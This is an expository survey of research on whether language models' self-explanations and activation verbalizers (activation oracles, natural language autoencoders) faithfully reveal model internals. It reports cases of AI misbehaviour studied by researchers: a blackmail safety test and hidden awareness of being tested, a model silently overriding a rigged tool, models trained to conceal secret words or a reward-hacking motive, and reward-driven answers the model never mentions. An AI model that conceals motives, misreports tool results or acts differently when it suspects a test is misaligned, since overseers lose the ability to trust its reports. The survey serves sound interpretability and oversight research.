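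An observer may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, observers given only the task and the category names scored above 70 percent. The classifier had answered half of the questions correctly, so an observer that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50 percent. The observers evidently shared many of the classifier's mistakes, and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy without explanations, so shared knowledge can't produce a gain by itself. But it makes a small gain hard to interpret, because the explanation may be uninformative or the observer may not be using it.

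### Behavior in real conversations

A table of patients has a limited number of features to cite, but in ordinary use a model's behavior can depend on almost anything in the conversation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts at explaining a short program, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that one of the program's functions returns. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently misled it about the arithmetic.

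Karvonen and colleagues then asked an observer to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Tools that translate the model's activations into words did not improve the observer's predictions.

This result doesn't conflict with Mayne and colleagues', because it concerns tools, not the models' own explanations. The behavior also differed. Someone who knows what usually matters in heart disease can guess why a model diagnosed it, but would be unlikely to guess that a variable's name had caused a calculation error. A self-explanation based on sensible criteria might not help with such an error either. It might also help an experienced engineer less than a novice, since the stronger observers in Mayne and colleagues' study gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

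Training the models themselves worked better. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior, the models also did better on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results.

### Reports that follow the framing

A model can also report its own condition, such as being uncertain or stuck. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested such reports by giving four leading models of 2025 an impossible task. The models had to submit data to a program that rejected each submission for a new reason, and they rated their own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. In some runs, they were also offered a tool described as resetting their internal processing and relieving strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

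The models' ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used the reset tool, although the task was still impossible. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in every model. The reset tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when its message contained no language of relief. When Szeider then told the models to rate only their progress and treat the tool's language as cosmetic, the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

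The state of the task stayed the same in this experiment, but the models' internal states may have changed. Szeider compares this possibility to a placebo, where a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be accurately reporting a real change. Without examining the activations, nobody can tell whether the models misreported an unchanged state or correctly reported a changed one. In both cases, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

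Szeider's result is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' because the two concern different kinds of statement. A model could cite the evidence behind a diagnosis well enough to help an observer and still rate its own strain according to a tool's description. The engineer therefore needs to test "I reported a leak because the oil level fell" and "I am confident in this diagnosis" separately. To test the second, the engineer could note in the log that someone has just recalibrated the model. If the model's stated confidence rises although the evidence is the same, that confidence does not measure the evidence.

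### Reasons for doubt

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" for three reasons. First, the paper argues that a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to the process that produced its answer. Second, asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain. Third, models tend to flatter users and invent facts, so their explanations can be coherent but misleading.

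The first reason is stronger than the evidence supports. When a model writes an explanation in the same conversation, its layers can draw on the activations for the log and for its own answer, but experiments have to test whether it uses the relevant ones. The second reason depends on the set-up. Cheah and colleagues obtained the answer before asking for the explanation, but Mayne and colleagues varied the order, so some of their explanations may have shaped the answers. The third reason is correct, but we need the rate of misleading explanations to know how often it happens.

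Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the tests. Models may give different answers on different runs, and trivial edits such as removing a comma can change an answer. An inserted word might therefore change a verdict for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning, and then there may be no sensible explanation to give. Models can also answer from general knowledge when the relevant evidence is missing. Real records and repeated runs reduce these problems, so the results of Mayne and colleagues and of Karvonen and colleagues deserve more weight than a single changed answer.

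### Privileged access

*Privileged access* means being able to know one's own states in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behavior. If language models had something similar, their explanations could contain information that no observer could work out from the models' inputs and outputs.

A correct self-report doesn't establish that a model can explain its own interpretation. For example, a language model can sometimes tell from a sentence it has just written whether it was set to a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that the model's answer depends on the style of the sentence, and that a different model reading the same text does just as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result for grammar. Models'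 judgments of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own workings by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations removed 30.2 to 35.9 percent of the observers' errors, depending on the family, and the substitutes removed 28.0 to 33.2 percent. The advantage of self-explanations was consistent but small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, so the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

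Even the remaining tenth can be explained without introspection. Suppose a model has learned to treat age as very important in heart disease. It will give age a lot of weight in a diagnosis and mention age when asked to justify that diagnosis. The explanation matches the decision because both depend on what the model has learned about medicine, and an explanation from a model that had learned something different would match the decision less well.

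An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues avoids this problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes it as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy. Each person had random weights for five features, and the training data contained only their choices. When the models were asked how heavily they had weighted each feature, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. Models without this training could not guess the weights. Training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 on new kinds of choice. The reports couldn't have come from common sense, but they might have come from stored facts about the model's preferences rather than from observing any particular decision.

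Other evidence is mixed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer questions about its own behavior did better than outside models trained on the same data, but acknowledges that the model may only have learned to predict that behavior well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats introspection as a hypothesis with results on both sides. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often can't establish whether a model is introspecting, so researchers also need evidence from inside the model.

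### Explanations that keep up with behavior

Guo, Ruis and colleagues provide some of that evidence in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They took the correct answers from the model's behavior before training, and they penalized changes in its ordinary behavior. Some of its behavior changed anyway, so the answers it was trained on were partly out of date.

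Where the model's old and new behavior called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behavior in 79 percent of cases for hints, 82 percent for moral judgments of personal stories, and 63 percent for refusals of requests. This is surprising because one would expect the model to repeat the outdated labels. Without the penalty, the model's behavior drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the old behavior better than the new.

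The explanations also covered behavior that the model learned later. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer nonsense questions about invented things, without showing it any explanations of those answers. For 90.5 percent of these questions, it then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer. A copy that had not learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance. If a monitoring model behaved similarly, an update that made it more sensitive to wet decks could also change its explanations, without anyone writing new examples.

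To see why, the researchers copied activations from one question to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. The answer and explanation apparently depend on much of the same internal processing. This is the best evidence here against the claim that a model has no access to what produced its answer, but it is narrow. Each model learned one kind of question about one kind of cue, and the question named the cue, so the model didn't have to find out for itself what had influenced it.

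### A stricter standard for introspection

Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection. A report must depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input, and the model must represent something about those states, such as "this answer was a guess". They argue that existing experiments don't establish both conditions.

In one kind of experiment, researchers compute a label from a model's activations for each of several sentences, show the model these examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Success may not require access to the activations, because Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well as the models or better using only the numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them. When they used arbitrary labels that didn't follow the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

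In an experiment of the other kind, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activations of Claude models. The models sometimes reported an injected thought, and seldom reported one when there was none. Singh and colleagues got the same result with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B. They then left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Both models often reported an injected thought here too, and they couldn't tell the prompt from an injection even when "the prompt" was one of the possible answers. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

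Models trained to describe activations do better with their own than with another model's. Singh and colleagues attribute this apparent advantage to architecture, because a model already works with numbers arranged in the same way as its own activations. Their explanation applies to these trained models, not to Mayne and colleagues' result, in which models explained answers to ordinary questions.

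An engineer who wants a faithful account doesn't need the model to meet this stricter standard. The engineer needs the process that produced the verdict to also determine the explanation. The compressor's pressure switch can give a faithful message in this way, although it has no representation of its own workings. Guo and colleagues' experiment is directly relevant to whether a model's explanation is faithful, even if their model doesn't introspect in Singh and colleagues' sense.

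### What successful prediction says about an interpretation

Suppose a monitoring model reports a leak and explains that the oil level fell together with the pressure. From this explanation, an engineer predicts that the model would not report a leak if the pressure fell but the oil level stayed steady. When the engineer tests that case, the model reports no leak. The explanation led to a correct prediction, so it carries information about how the model's verdict depends on the evidence.

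Two quite different programs could pass in the same way. One might compute an internal state that stands for a leak, use it to work out that the bearings are in danger, and report the leak. The other might have learned to print "leak" whenever both readings fall, with no internal state for the leak. The same explanation would predict both programs' verdicts perfectly. It would describe what the verdicts depend on but not how either program got to them from the readings, so it couldn't show which program had interpreted the situation.

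A model might predict its own behavior without knowing why it behaves that way. If someone asked it whether it would still report a leak if the deck were dry, it could work out how it would respond to a log describing a dry deck and give that answer. Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own responses, recognized this possibility, according to Singh and colleagues. A person can also find that a joke is no longer funny without its last word and still be unable to say what made it funny.

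An engineer who knows what the verdict depends on knows which reading to check first. But to learn whether the model represented a leak in reaching that verdict, someone has to examine the model's internal states between the readings and the report.

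## Translating a model's internal states into words

A probe can test whether a monitoring model represented a leak, but only if someone thought to train it to detect leaks. If the model represented the oil on the deck as hydraulic fluid from a crane, the probe would only return a negative result. A *verbalizer* is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Its output isn't limited to a fixed set of answers, so it could describe an interpretation that nobody expected. But a verbalizer is itself a language model, and it can produce fluent but inaccurate descriptions of the activations.

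### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer that answers questions. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe the usual design. The model under examination reads a text, and the software saves its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle is a copy of the same model with some additional trained weights. Its prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" At each placeholder, the software adds a saved activation to the oracle's own. If **r** is the oracle's activation and **h** the saved one, the result is

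**r** + |**r**| × **h** / |**h**|

where |**r**| and |**h**| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The oracle thus receives the direction of **h**, scaled to match its own activation, and then answers the question as it would any other.

Oracles learn from about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's hidden instructions or about the words next to the saved activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this restricts the training to facts researchers can establish by other means. The training can't include questions like "What does the model think is wrong with the compressor?" because nobody can supply the right answer.

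An oracle can also guess from the question instead of reading the model's internal states. It could say that the model suspects a leak only because leaks are common in engine rooms. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One oracle was asked why a model had given its answer about bypassing electronic locks, and it invented a reason about how memorable a brand name was.

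### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which needs neither labeled answers nor a question. It adds two further copies of the language model under examination. The first is the verbalizer, which receives a single activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The other is the *reconstructor*, which receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If **h** is the original activation and **ĥ** the reconstruction, the error is

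‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the corresponding numbers. Training reduces the average error over many activations:

1. The researchers cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbalizer practices writing these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor practices producing the activations from the summaries. Without this *warm start*, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word.
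2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning rewards it more the smaller the reconstructor's error is, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the style of the warm start.
3. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to reproduce the activations from the new descriptions.

The reconstruction error does not require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check the finished system for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

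The researchers measure progress by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose a model has activations of only two numbers and has read two logs:

| | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Log of a leak** | (4, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 |
| **Log of a failing pump** | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | 2 |

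The average error is 1.5. The mean activation is (2, 2), and guessing it would give a squared error of 5 for each log. The FVE is therefore 1 − 1.5 / 5 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and descriptions no better than guessing the mean would score 0.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the method first rescales every activation to the same length. The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The FVE is calculated without checking the statements in the descriptions against facts, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 percent of them are true.

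### A mistaken nationality and a rigged tool

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian long before the reply, and before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used, and almost never any other foreign language.

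The model seemed to have interpreted the user as someone whose real language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The model's interpretation was false, but a largely faithful description of it led the researchers to the cause of the fault. Their discovery doesn't confirm every phrase in the descriptions, because the same training data could have taught the model to switch languages on certain cues without representing anything about the user.

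In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to use a calculation tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

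The researchers checked this account with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the problem, contributed more to the output than a feature for the tool's 92. This supports the claim about the earlier answer. It is weaker evidence about deception, because the graph could show the same pattern whether or not the model represented its report as misleading.

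### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may also interpret its own situation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that recent Claude models increasingly suspect that simulated safety scenarios are tests, and sometimes write this in their reasoning. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test, but one description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

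Nobody can directly observe whether the model represented the scenario as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make this more or less likely. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the conversation as showing awareness if a grading model flagged at least one. The grading model's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

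- **Tests and real use.** Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent in real conversations.
- **Steering.** The researchers compared the model's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested with those for a matching prompt without that statement. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
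- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to resemble ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The measure flagged two of 50 coding sessions from Anthropic staff, or 4 percent, and both were conversations about designing tests. Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

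These rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would tend to raise the rates, because it would give more chances for a flag. Sampling can also miss a suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated it, and even the descriptions of activations next to those written suspicions didn't mention suspicion. Describing every token would take a lot of computation, because each description is about 500 tokens long.

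### How often descriptions confabulate

The descriptions often contain made-up details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text the model read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims against that text. False claims were common, and their frequency stayed about the same throughout training.

Claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description gave the correct subject but named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were also more often true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. An engineer should therefore give more weight to "loss of oil" at ten tokens in a row than to "the joint behind the cooler" at one. A repeated claim can still be false, because neighboring activations can be similar enough for the verbalizer to make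 the same mistake on each.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how useful and how well supported the descriptions are. They tested the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four openly available models. A judging model that received only a description had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. In a separate test, it received the text as well and checked each claim against it. The results, in percent, were:

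| Model described | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 |

A description can evidently carry a lot of information even when most of its claims lack support. But the last column overstates the share of claims that are false, because it counts any claim that the text neither states nor implies. That could include a correct statement about what the model expected to come next.

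Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims in the descriptions became more frequent as reconstruction improved. For Claude, the rate stayed flat, perhaps because the two studies used different models, judges and definitions of a false claim.

### Where the false details come from

One source of false claims in these descriptions is the reward, which depends on how closely a reconstructor can recover the original activation from the description. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". These wrong names still indicate that the activation concerns a person's full name, and probably allow a closer reconstruction than no name would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually harmed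 the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. They also found that deleting a false claim did more harm if the claim was related to the text, so a false but related claim can earn some reward.

The squared error also gives no credit for some true information. Suppose a description narrows the possibilities to two activations that point in opposite directions. Their average is zero, which doesn't help a reconstructor that must return a single answer, so the verbalizer gets no credit for ruling out all the others. Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trained it to remove the noise. The noisy copy usually lies closer to one of the two possibilities, so ruling out the others helps. This change lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The descriptions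 kept most of their usefulness, but 61 to 73 percent of claims still lacked support.

The warm start also affects how plausible an autoencoder's descriptions are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner started one autoencoder on deliberately implausible descriptions. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one. However, a judging model rated only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal autoencoder. The normal autoencoder's descriptions had also become less plausible during training, starting at 21 percent.

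A verbalizer can also add information from its own training. Denamganaï cites work by Millicent Li and colleagues showing that verbalizers often report this information instead of what the model they describe has learned. If an activation represents only low oil pressure, the verbalizer may add a worn pump because pumps often cause low pressure. This is hard to detect because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so the two contain much of the same information. The engineer might wrongly conclude that the pump was part of the model's interpretation.

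*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual objection to verbalizers, which is that they may simply rewrite the text the model is processing. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that they can do more. The researchers did arithmetic on activations for single words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the expected result is "queen", and had a verbalizer describe the combined activation. No text had produced that activation, so there was nothing to rewrite. At the most informative position, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. The verbalizer might have worked out the expected word from traces of the two added words, but descriptions that mentioned neither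 contained it even more often.

### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used causal interventions to test descriptions of the model's internal states. One test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and descriptions of its state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one activation from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In other runs the verse was partly incoherent, with endings such as "that of a mouse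 in a house of a cat".

Adding a direction associated with "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't name any number for it to repeat.

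The result is fragile. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service. Both experiments show that a description can identify an internal state that affects the output.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it is right about what the activation does. In their example, a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the activation from the first part alone, so the second part could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

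In the compressor example, the verbalizer might produce the description "oil on the deck, which is why the model will report a leak" when the model will actually report the leak because of the pressure. The words "oil", "deck" and "leak" could still lead the reconstructor to the right activation, and the verbalizer would then be rewarded for a false explanation. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that descriptive words can affect the reconstruction, but the score measures only whether those words bring it closer to the original activation.

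Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will learn the truth from the descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "pump" and "joint" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the internal state. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but the engineer would take apart the wrong component.

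The editing experiments partly answer the objection, because they changed a state and checked the output. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's behavior changed, but say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They are right, so each experiment supports only the claim it tested. The couplet experiment is evidence that the state at the line break influences the rhyme, and the experiment with odd and even numbers is evidence that a state connected with the reward influences the choice of number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and call this second state the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the difference added to the state may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized, in which case the result wouldn't show what the original state was.

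The evidence on test awareness is more open to the objection. According to Šekrst and Geld, the three manipulations show that some state differs between tests and real use, but that state might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. This explanation fits the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts well, but it fits the steering experiment less well because the added direction came from prompts that differed in whether they stated that the model was being tested. However, the experiments measured changes in the descriptions, not whether the suspicion affected the model's behavior. A more direct test would be to change "constructed scenario" to "real emergency" in the description, add the resulting difference to the model's activation, and check whether the model became more likely to blackmail the engineer.

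Šekrst and Geld propose a similar test for any claim about what a state does. Researchers would edit the claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and check whether its behavior matches the claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other methods. But Šekrst and Geld worry that there may be no other way to confirm hypotheses about hidden goals or deliberate deception, which are the main reasons for wanting such a tool.

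### Whether a reader can tell true accounts from false ones

Denamganaï used a language model in place of human readers to test how much people could learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, the reader received a description of one activation and a list of nine short accounts. One account was true, and the other eight were copies of it with one or two claims changed. The wording of some lists reveals the true account, so Denamganaï also measured the reader's score with a description of an unrelated conversation, as a baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.563 with the unrelated description and 0.615 with the right one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The right description closed only 12 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

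For Gemma-3-12B, the descriptions closed about 25 percent of the gap, and for both models the conversation itself closed more than 90 percent. The same descriptions worked much better when the task was to tell which of several conversations an activation came from. This is what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the descriptions identified the activation but often lacked the details needed to distinguish a true account from a similar false one.

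These accounts concerned only what was in the conversation, so anyone could have checked them by reading it. Denamganaï therefore adapted the hint experiment, in which a professor's supposed opinion may change a model's answer. Reading the conversation doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer, because a model that follows the hint gives the same answer as one that already agreed with it. A linear probe could distinguish these cases fairly well from the activation just before the answer. But none of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. They referred to the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due.

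The models answered without written reasoning, and descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint. Still, the description omitted the reason for the answer, even though the activation contained it. This omission may help explain why tools that put activations into words did not help observers predict a model's behavior in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. A verbalizer might similarly describe the compressor and leave out the previous watch's remark in the log, even if that remark had swayed the monitoring model.

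### Hidden words and blind spots

To test whether verbalizers can reveal information that a model conceals, researchers can train the model to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports this test on 12 models, each of which concealed "moon", "ship" or "snow". Verbalizers trained only on the original models, before those models learned a secret, named the word at 14 to 27 percent of tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation from the activation of the model trained to conceal the word, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models they tested, even at tokens before the user's message.

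Anthropic ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and had learned to conceal the motive behind them. An AI investigator with access to the descriptions, but not to the training data, found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internal states. These descriptions came from a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive, so an investigator who chose the wrong layer could miss it.

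Specialized training can make a verbalizer worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained activation oracles on models that concealed a word, expecting each oracle to become especially good at finding its own model's word. With models that freely gave hints, an ordinary oracle named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models with a different secret and only 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word in these oracles' activations, so the information had reached them but didn't appear in their answers.

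This may be because the word was present throughout the oracle's training and so never helped it distinguish between answers. If so, an oracle trained only on a monitoring model whose inputs are always about compressors might learn to leave out whatever that model always represents. An engineer might then wrongly conclude from the omission that the model has no standing assumption about the machine.

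### How much confidence an answer deserves

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence should be correct. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of estimating confidence for four activation oracles, again with secret words. The oracles were right 17 to 65 percent of the time.

Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful information. In one example, an oracle reported 100 percent confidence in a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. Asking it each question 20 times was more informative, because the right answer came up 75 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent. When the oracle answered in its own words, how often its answers agreed gave the best-calibrated confidence without much labeled data. An oracle can still be consistently wrong,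 for example because of a blind spot.

When researchers could list all the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better than letting it answer freely, partly because free answers are often generic words such as "secret". Scoring raised accuracy for every oracle, more than doubling it in the best case, and was also the best way to separate right answers from wrong ones. An engineer could similarly list a leak, a failing pump and a faulty sensor, and have the oracle score how well each matches the monitoring model's activations. But the oracle would always choose something from the list, so if the model had interpreted the oil as fluid from the crane, the engineer would get a wrong answer, possibly with a high score.

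## Whether a person can understand the situation from the account

An engineer who answers the compressor alarm at night needs to understand both the compressor and the program that monitors it. If the program displays "Oil is escaping behind the cooler. Air for four more engine starts," the engineer learns what has happened and what it means for the crew. But the message leaves out that the camera failed at midnight, so the program has had no view of the deck since, and that the program will stop the compressor in two minutes. If the display instead reads "Camera offline. Verdict based on pressure and oil level. Shutdown in two minutes," the engineer knows what the verdict is based on and what the program will do, but still has to work out what is wrong with the compressor.

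The fourth condition for an adequate account, that a recipient can understand and check it, applies to both kinds of information. Only experiments with people can show whether an account meets this condition, and their results depend heavily on what they measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its *utility*, which is whether it helps people achieve goals such as making more accurate decisions.

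### What a person needs to know about the AI

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) applies Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection to the behavior of an AI system. At the first level, an explanation covers what the system did or decided. At the second, it covers why, and how that serves the system's goals. At the third, it covers what the system will do next, or what it would do if circumstances changed. People in different jobs need different parts of this, so designers should first work out what decisions each person makes and what information those decisions require.

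Sanneman and Shah recommend measuring understanding with a test that Endsley developed. Researchers run a simulation, freeze it at random moments, and ask questions about each level. They mark the answers right or wrong, so people get no credit for only feeling well informed. The framework also covers mental workload and *calibrated* trust, which means trusting a system only as far as its performance warrants.

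SAFE-AI concerns the AI's behavior, which is only part of what the engineer needs to know. If the engineer asks why the program stopped the compressor, "because there is a leak" may be a faithful answer, but it takes the leak for granted. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) points out a similar gap in automated driving, where most explanations of what a car will do assume that the car has perceived the road correctly. A test for the compressor would therefore need questions about the machine as well as the program:

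| Level | About the program | About the compressor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which readings did it use? | How much oil is left? |
| Comprehension | Why did it report a leak and not a failing pump? | Why has the pressure fallen? |
| Projection | What would it report if the oil level held steady? | How soon will the bearings be in danger? |

Researchers should score the two columns separately. If the program's interpretation is false but its account of that interpretation is faithful, an engineer who believes the account could answer every question about the program correctly and still be wrong about why the pressure has fallen.

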